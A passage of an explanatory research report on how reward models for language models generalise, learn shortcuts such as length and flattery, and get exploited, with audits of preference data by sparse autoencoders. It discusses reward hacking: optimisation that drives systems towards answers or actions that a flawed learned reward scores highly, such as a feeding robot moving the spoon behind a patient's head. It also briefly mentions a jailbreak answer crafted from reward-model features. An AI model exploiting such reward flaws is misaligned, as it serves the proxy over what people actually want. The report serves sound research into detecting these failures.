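|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same examples, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New maths examples | 97.1% | 97.2% |
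| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The tests in this table use new wordings and subjects, but none deliberately introduces a new criterion. Even so, the result in the last row is discouraging, because a model that was almost perfect at recognising correct maths did no better than chance at judging chat and code.

The implicit models did better when the subject changed (third row), and Razin and colleagues don't know why. Some researchers had suggested that implicit models do worse elsewhere because they have to learn to produce good answers, which can be harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues rule this out. They trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model was right on 99.3% of test pairs, even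 though it couldn't produce a single valid route.

Both learners had seen the same comparisons and could fit them, but they disagreed about nearly every reworded answer because their inductive biases differed. That difference came from a choice that most designers would consider a technical detail.

### Learning from answers that nobody has rated

If pretraining supplies the features, more pretraining on the right kind of text might improve them. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a reward model trained in two stages. In the first, a language model learns to write two different answers to each prompt, without being told which is better. In the second, it reads a prompt with two answers and learns to output "A" or "B" for the one people preferred.

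The second stage also uses label smoothing, which aims for 90% confidence in each label and not 100%. If $d$ is the model's lead for the preferred answer, the loss becomes

$$-\ln \sigma(d) + 0.1\,d$$

which is lowest at $d = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. The ordinary loss keeps falling as $d$ grows, so it always rewards the model for becoming more certain.

Wang and colleagues compared GRAM with a standard reward model and with one that also prints "A" or "B" but skips the first stage. On new examples from the collection used for training, GRAM got 70.4%, the standard model 69.3% and the model without the first stage 66.8%. They then used *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark of better and worse answers to questions about chat, reasoning and safety. The prompts and the sources of the answers were new to the models. GRAM's lead over both models was larger on this benchmark, where it got 85.1%, the standard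 model 74.1% and the model without the first stage 80.0%.

Label smoothing alone raised that last figure only to 80.7%, so the first stage probably accounts for most of GRAM's gain. The first stage used the same 400,000 pairs of answers as the second, with the labels hidden, so GRAM improved without any further information about what people prefer.

The researchers also adapted the models to judging summaries, using 5,000 rated examples. A model scored 56.5% without the first stage, 67.4% with a first stage that left out summaries, 71.6% with one that used a general mixture, and 74.7% with one that used only summaries. Separately, the full GRAM model scored 75.6% after training on 3,000 rated summaries, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on 92,000. What makes a good summary may well be a new weighting or even a new criterion for these models, but they learned it from thousands of human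 labels. The results show how well the models learn a new preference from relatively few labels, and are little evidence of how they handle preferences for which they have none.

### Length, flattery and other shortcuts

A reward model can predict people's choices from a feature that only correlates with what they want. Suppose people pick the longer of two answers 80% of the time because longer answers in this data are usually more accurate. A model that only counts words will correctly predict about 80% of choices on new pairs from the same source. Training a language model against it will make the answers longer, but not necessarily more accurate.

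Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, call such features shortcuts and propose a method, PRISM, for reducing several of them together. A program measures each answer's length and the variety of its vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates other properties, including how much the answer flatters the user. PRISM then changes the training in two ways:

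- It demands a slightly larger lead for the chosen answer when the two answers have similar shortcut features. Pairs in which the shortcut can't explain the choice therefore count for more. The effect is small, because the weight on this term never exceeds 0.1. For two answers with equal scores, it raises the push from 0.5 to at most 0.525.
- It adds a penalty for the squared correlation between the model's scores and each shortcut, calculated over a batch of answers.

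PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with an answer's length, tone or flattery. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 87.8%, compared with 83.6% for a standard model built on a language model of the same size. Ye and colleagues also tested PRISM on RM-Bench, another set of new prompts and answers, which varies the style of an answer separately from its correctness. PRISM averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the next best model in their comparison.

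PRISM scored below that average on the hard pairs, getting 46.9%, which is worse than guessing, compared with 90.6% on the easy ones. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the hard pairs as setting a correct, concise answer against a wrong one with more detail and formatting. So a model whose scores have almost no correlation with length overall can still favour the wrong answer when it is the more elaborate one.

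PRISM also depends on a list, in this case of features that should not affect the reward. The model can still use any shortcut that nobody thought to list, much as the coffee robot lacked any wish that nobody had thought of. The designers also have to know which features are shortcuts. The features that GPT-4o rated included flattery, but also creativity and helpfulness, which people often want. If thorough answers tend to be longer, even a perfect reward model's scores would correlate with length, and penalising that correlation would make the model worse.

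### Criteria given in words

A more direct approach is to include the criterion in the reward model's input. Such a principle-following reward model computes a score $r(p, x, y)$, where $p$ is a sentence such as "prefer clear, concise language without jargon". Unlike an ordinary reward model, it can match the preferences of two readers who disagree, provided that someone writes down what each of them wants.

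To test this on unseen criteria, Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of an answer. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for a benchmark, RABench. Ten language models wrote answers for each combination of principle and prompt. Four stronger models then scored and ranked the answers, and an algorithm extracted the longest ordering on which enough of the four agreed. Two people checked each ordering in the benchmark, and Yu and colleagues kept those that both accepted. This left 1,002 orderings, equivalent to about 31,800 pairs of answers.

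Their reward model, RewardAnything, is a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B that they trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before it scores and ranks the answers. On the 50 unseen principles, the results were:

| Model | Correct pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| RewardAnything without written reasoning | 73.9% |
| FsfairX, an ordinary reward model | 71.4% |
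| Qwen3-8B before this training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything without principles | 67.4% |
| RewardAnything, trained by imitation instead of reinforcement | 62.3% |

Of the tests in this section, Yu and colleagues' comes closest to presenting a new criterion. Training on 150 principles raised accuracy on 50 others by more than ten points, while the same training without the principles lowered it. The model trained by imitation on the same data did worst, which they take as a sign that it memorised its examples.

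Many of the unseen principles may resemble ones from training, because the same people wrote all 200 in the same five categories. The same four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, also judged the answers for both training and the benchmark, so part of RewardAnything's score may come from having learned their preferences. FsfairX learned one fixed set of preferences and still scored 71.4%, so general quality probably decides many of the pairs regardless of the principle.

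RABench uses different answers for each principle. A stricter test would use the same two answers twice, once with the principle "be brief" and once with "explain everything". A model that ignored the principle would get exactly half of these comparisons right.

Yu and colleagues also ran their model on RM-Bench, with a principle that put accuracy above style and length. It scored 84.4% on the hard pairs, compared with 46.9% for PRISM. Qwen3-8B already scored 74.4% before the new training, so most of that difference didn't come from the training. The principle also describes exactly what the hard pairs test. Still, writing a principle is an easy way to remove a shortcut that someone has already noticed.

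In a further experiment, a language model trained on 2,000 prompts with RewardAnything as its only source of reward and no preference data. RewardAnything scored responses against a newly written principle that was not among the 200, which was to refuse harmful requests gently and offer an alternative, while refusing as few harmless requests as possible. After training, the language model refused slightly fewer harmless requests, and more of its refusals of harmful ones were constructive.

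In all of these tests, a person chose the criterion and described it in words that appeared often in the language model's pretraining data. The model had to apply "gentle" to new answers, which is real generalisation, but it didn't have to infer from anyone's choices that gentleness mattered.

### RewardBench 2

The broadest of these tests, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), is a successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of them are unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots. The answers came from 20 language models and some human writers. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench.

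Some of that drop may come from the format. If a model gets each pair right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will rank the good answer above all three bad ones only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time. (Real errors are not independent, because all three comparisons share the same good answer.)

These are some of the scores in the 2025 paper:

| Category | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to judge | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 |
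|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 37.5 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 67.2 |
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 76.7 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 91.7 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 75.3 |

"Focus" tests whether an answer is on topic. "Ties" has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which have several equally good answers. A model does well on "Ties" if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

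Most of the benchmark tests reward models on new prompts and new sources of answers. The precise-instruction questions come closer to testing new criteria, because each prompt includes an unusual demand, such as answering without the letter "u". All four models scored lowest in this category. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 chose the right answer to 96.9% of the safety questions but only 37.5% of the precise-instruction questions, not far above guessing. A plausible reason is that preference data contain many examples of good and bad refusals but hardly any of answers without a "u". A short program can easily recognise such an answer, so the difficulty is in judging answers by a requirement stated in the prompt.

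Researchers were still using the benchmark a year later. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, reports results on all of its categories except Ties. The scores above are from 2025, so they don't cover the newest models.

A reward model with a high benchmark score may also fail to train a good language model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues report that scores on the new benchmark predict performance well when a reward model only has to pick the best of several finished answers. For RLHF, they found that results can be much worse if the reward model comes from a different model family than the language model being trained, even if the reward model has the highest score.

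### Accurate rankings and bad behaviour

A clear early example of the problem comes from simulated robots. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained neural reward models on 52,326 comparisons per task. The comparisons followed a known reward function, so they could check the outcome. They then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one:

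| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Weak training of the robots can't explain this, because in all three tasks the learned reward gave the unsuccessful robot a higher score than the successful one.

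In the feeding task, the true reward depended on the distance between the spoon and the patient's mouth, but the learned reward used the signed distance, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. Both rewards rank positions in front of the face in the same order, with 2 cm scoring higher than 10 cm. But 10 cm behind the mouth, the signed distance is $-10$, which scores higher than zero under the learned reward, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Hardly any training or test examples included positions there, so the error barely affected the accuracy.

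This is causal confusion, in which a learner relies on something that accompanies the cause of people's preferences. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion" when it happens in reward learning. Tien and colleagues had made sure the input contained everything needed to compute the true reward, so the problem was underdetermination, and a wider candidate set would not have helped. In the reaching task, performance improved drastically when they narrowed the set by removing inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as the angles of the robot's joints.

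*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, which is the reward lost by optimising the learned function instead of the true one. But for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model with that error can still lead to high regret.

A reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of regret. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, worth 1 to 100 points, which makes 4,950 pairs. One reward model ranks them all correctly except that it puts the worst answer first. It gets 99 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 98%, but a language model that maximises its score always gives the worst answer. A second reward model puts the best answer first and the other 99 in reverse order. It gets only 99 pairs right, for an accuracy of 2%, but a language model that maximises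 its score always gives the best answer.

That example counts all pairs equally, but real test pairs usually consist of answers that a language model is likely to write. Suppose the language model writes a certain kind of bad answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward model gives that kind the highest score. A test with 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 answers, so there is an 82% chance that none of them is the bad kind and the test misses the error.

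Whether the flaw then does any harm depends on how hard the system optimises. If it writes 16 answers and returns the one with the highest score, the bad kind wins about 0.16% of the time. With 244 answers, it wins about 2.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues ran an experiment of this type with up to 244 answers per prompt, using a separately trained reward model as the judge of real quality. With the reward models they compared GRAM to, quality began to fall beyond roughly 54 answers, while GRAM avoided most of the decline. (The judge was a learned model too, so it may share some of their mistakes.)

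Reinforcement learning can go much further, because it changes how often the language model writes each answer. Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

If every other answer has the same score and the bad kind scores $5\lambda$ more, its probability rises from 0.01% to about 1.5%. If it scores $10\lambda$ more, its probability rises to about 69%. The penalty gives real protection in the first case but almost none in the second, even though accuracy on held-out pairs is the same in both. Fluri and colleagues also show that penalties of this type don't remove the problem in general.

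Developers can get better evidence by training a system on the reward model and looking at what it does. Tien and colleagues also recommend collecting new comparisons during training, so that people can judge the behaviour the reward model has started to favour. In the feeding task, a few comparisons between a spoon at the patient's mouth and a spoon behind her head would have been strong evidence against the signed distance.

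## Audits of what preference data teach without anyone listing it

Tien and colleagues could tell that their feeding robot had learned the signed distance because they had written the true reward themselves. Nobody has such a formula for what people want from a chatbot. Developers can check a reward model only for shortcuts that somebody has already thought of, such as length. Several research groups have therefore tried to identify the features in preference data and reward models without listing candidates first.

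### Sparse autoencoders

Each number in a language model's hidden representation usually responds to many unrelated things, so inspecting them one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the whole list of numbers, $x$, as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern of numbers, $z_i$ measures how strongly the text shows that pattern, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the dictionary so that the sum comes close to $x$ even though nearly all the $z_i$ are zero. Because each text can use only a few entries, the network does best if each entry represents something that recurs. No one specifies the entries in advance. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes, for example, an autoencoder trained on news headlines that had entries for protests, economic inequality and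 cats.

### From pairs of answers to a list of preferences

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use this tool to audit preference data. Their method, which they first released in October 2025, has three steps:

1. **Encode the pairs.** An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers. The researchers subtract the numbers for answer B from those for answer A, and train an autoencoder to rebuild these differences from 32 features. On average, only four are active in any pair. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
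2. **Describe the features.** GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the answers apart, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and judges, from the description alone, which answer has more of the feature. The researchers keep the description if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values.
3. **Test them against the labels.** For each feature $z_j$, they fit

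$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count. They then report how much the feature changes an answer's predicted chance of winning when length stays the same.

Step 3 is the first to use people's choices. The first two steps show what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the differences between answers that the data could show people's opinions on. If the two answers in every pair reflect the same values, whether secular or traditional, no set of labels can show which values people prefer.

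What preference data teach depends on where the answers come from, as the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets show. Participants in both received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers that were meant to reflect diverse values, and these differed more in content.

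### Preferences nobody had listed

The audit covered seven datasets, including votes from LMArena (a website where users compare chatbots), Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, because embeddings probably don't record whether an answer is right. These are some of the features they found:

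| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
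| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

LMArena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers, while HH-RLHF annotators marked down answers that complied with harmful requests. Developers often mix such datasets, so a single reward model may be trained on contradictory preferences.

The result for sustainability is harder to interpret. About three quarters of the Community Alignment participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so general hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain it. The examples suggest that participants may simply have disliked irrelevant advice. When a beginner asked how to build a website, for instance, one answer told them to consider its environmental impact and choose a host that uses renewable energy.

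The labels fit both "sustainability is bad" and "irrelevant advice is bad". A reward model that learned the first, cruder rule would mark down good answers to someone who asks how to cut their household's emissions. Movva and colleagues warn about this risk. Comparisons of answers to questions about sustainability would distinguish the two rules.

### Whether the reward model learns them too

A feature can predict people's choices without having much effect on a reward model trained on those choices. To check for an effect, Movva and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the LMArena votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. It picked the right answer 8.9% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it usually scored an unsafe answer above the safe one.

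They then found the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained the model again. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no clear change in its other scores. This is good evidence that the reward model had learned to penalise refusals from the votes, although nobody had written that down as a criterion. (Swapping the labels also adds 1,000 votes in favour of refusing, so the whole rise does not measure the harm done by the original votes.)

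Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the language model Tulu 3 had learned from its training data to add the phrase "I hope it is correct" when responding to maths prompts in a particular format.

Researchers can also apply an autoencoder to a reward model's internal activations. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes features found this way that raise or lower the scores given by a 7-billion-parameter model, and how they were used to write a "jailbreak" answer by hand. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o labelled the features of a reward model built around an autoencoder. One feature that tracked human preferences was active on ethical considerations such as privacy.

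### How much of the signal the features recover

Movva and colleagues compared their features with two predictors that are harder to interpret, the full embeddings and a fine-tuned reward model. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of "A wins" to a pair that A won than to a pair that B won. Guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows how much of the reward model's improvement over guessing the features achieved:

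| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%. Measured against the embeddings instead of the reward model, it is 84%.

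The list for HH-RLHF leaves out most of what a reward model can learn from that dataset. The autoencoder accounts for less than a third of the shortfall, because the embeddings themselves score only 0.647. The embeddings represent the answers without the prompt, so they can fail to capture whether an answer suits the question. Adding prompt-answer interaction terms raised their score to 0.674, which still leaves most of the gap unexplained.

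Some Community Alignment participants also explained their choices in writing, and the autoencoder never saw these explanations. Of 5,000 explanations, 60.4% mentioned at least one of the four features active in the pair being explained, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The features therefore overlap with the reasons people give, although people do not always know why they chose something.

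### Asking a language model for the principles

In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process by searching directly for a short written constitution that leads a language model to make the same choices as the people in the data.

Their program shows a language model one comparison at a time and prompts it for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and has a language model apply each one to the data. It then discards principles that don't help reproduce the labels and returns the best few.

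Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a set of human preferences to test whether the language model merely writes down what people usually want, a concern that also applies to ALGAE. Without a constitution, GPT-4o's choices matched 27% of the reversed labels. With a constitution derived from 65 reversed pairs, they matched 66% of the labels on 65 new pairs. The data had overridden the model's prior. However, reversing a familiar criterion is easier than discovering an unfamiliar one, since "prefer the less helpful answer" requires no concept that GPT-4o lacked.

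They also looked for biases in about 13,000 comparisons. When only one of two answers had a numbered list, people chose it about 72% of the time in PRISM and 62% in LMArena's data. A preference for neutrality over information predicted the choice 58% of the time in PRISM but 41% in LMArena's data, so users there more often chose the other answer.

Movva and colleagues compared their autoencoder method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features from each dataset. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 of the autoencoder's significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's. When both lists went into the same regression, 34 of the autoencoder's features and 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's remained significant, so each method had found preferences that the other missed. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to give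 broad principles and missed the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, it contributed eight significant features to the joint regression, while the autoencoder contributed four.

Findeis and colleagues caution that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that a principle can reproduce people's choices without being the reason for them. By default, their program drops any principle that applies to less than a tenth of the data, which removes clutter but could also remove a rare preference with serious consequences.

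### Building a reward model from the features

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) move from describing preferences to predicting them. They take an existing autoencoder for a language model and find the features that are active more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse. They keep 128 of each kind. For each answer, they measure how far the model's activations point in the directions of these 256 features, and train a small network to turn the measurements into a score. In this report's terms, the small network learns from supplied features, but they come from an autoencoder instead of a person.

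Liu and colleagues compared the selected directions with random ones, and with a version that used all the internal numbers. These are the percentages of pairs that each ranked correctly:

| What the small network received | Safety | Attempts to provoke harm | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| All internal numbers | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

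Using the selected directions instead of random ones reduced errors by 18% to 31%. But most of the accuracy did not depend on finding meaningful features, because measurements along 256 random directions already retain much of the information in the language model's representation.

Liu and colleagues also used the reward models to filter answer pairs for training a language model. Filtering with SparseRM gave better results than filtering with the version that used all the internal numbers, by 1.2 points on safety, 0.9 on attempts to provoke harm and 0.3 on truthfulness. Liu and colleagues conclude that SparseRM's features work better on answers unlike those in the training data. The gains are small, and all the tests concern safety and truthfulness, the same values the reward models had learned from labelled examples.

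### Finding concepts and using them

A broader test casts doubt on whether these features generalise better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a language model's internal numbers, on 113 tasks such as recognising the names of basketball players. Adding autoencoder features to a set of standard methods slightly lowered average performance. The features also didn't help when examples were few or labels were noisy. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, probes that used the features often did worse than ordinary probes.

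Peng, Movva and colleagues accept these results but argue that they concern probing rather than auditing. In a probing task, the researcher already knows which concept to detect. A classifier that reads the original numbers has an advantage there, because an autoencoder's reconstruction of them leaves out some information. In an audit, the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, and so needs a readable list of candidates.

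They add that unreliable features can still be useful in an audit. Suppose the sustainability feature is active in only half of the answers that mention sustainability. Once it has given researchers the idea, they can have a language model check every answer for sustainability and recalculate the effect. Movva and colleagues did this with 10,000 pairs from each dataset to compare preferences. They found, for example, that flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF.

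This guards well against false discoveries but not against omissions, because researchers can't check a concept that never appeared on the list. The distinction between finding concepts and using them is also less clear than it sounds. Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders to look for spurious correlations and poor-quality data, which is close to auditing, and got similar results with simple methods.

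Other comparisons favour autoencoders for this job. When Movva and colleagues replaced theirs with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, an average of only 4.9 of the 32 features had descriptions that passed their test, compared with 19.6. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with artificial patterns, such as Croatian writing full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their autoencoder recovered the patterns, while a language model that read the texts directly found them in some orderings and missed them in others. (Two of the researchers behind *Position* also worked on *What's In My Human Feedback?*, so they have a stake in the argument.)

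### Gaps in the list

A description may pass the test and still fit its feature loosely. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a description passes if the correlation between the feature's values and the judgements based on the description is about 0.18, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation. The average correlation across all 32 features was 0.33. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as a starting point and reading the examples behind them.

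The list of features also depends on the autoencoder's settings. On Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 32 features gave 24 distinct ones, and an autoencoder with 128 gave 72. Movva and colleagues also trained two autoencoders on HH-RLHF from different random starting points and report that most features in one had a close match in the other. Some of the matches they show are loose. For example, a feature for withholding guidance on "wrongdoing" in one run was matched with a feature for refusing advice on "violence or murder" in the other. An auditor concerned about fraud might read these two descriptions very differently.

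People can also remove entries from a feature dictionary. The autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 features, but about 4,000 had no description. They suggest this may be because the company that released it had removed many of the harmful ones. An audit that relied on this dictionary could therefore miss harmful content.

An audit of preference data cannot detect a value if the answers never differ in how well they satisfy it. Suppose people care whether an answer would hurt someone who has just been bereaved, but no two answers in the data differ in this way. The autoencoder then has no such difference to encode, and the labels record no choices based on it. An auditor could notice the gap only by thinking of the value first, but the audit was meant to remove the need to list values in advance.

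A reward model might still handle such a case well because of what its language model learned in pretraining. Researchers could test this by removing every pair in which one feature differs, training a reward model on the rest, and comparing its choices with people's judgements on new pairs that differ in that feature. Refusals would be a good feature to start with, since the audits have shown that people's votes on them vary widely between datasets. If the model agreed with LMArena users without having seen any of their votes on refusals, it must have learned that preference from something other than those votes.
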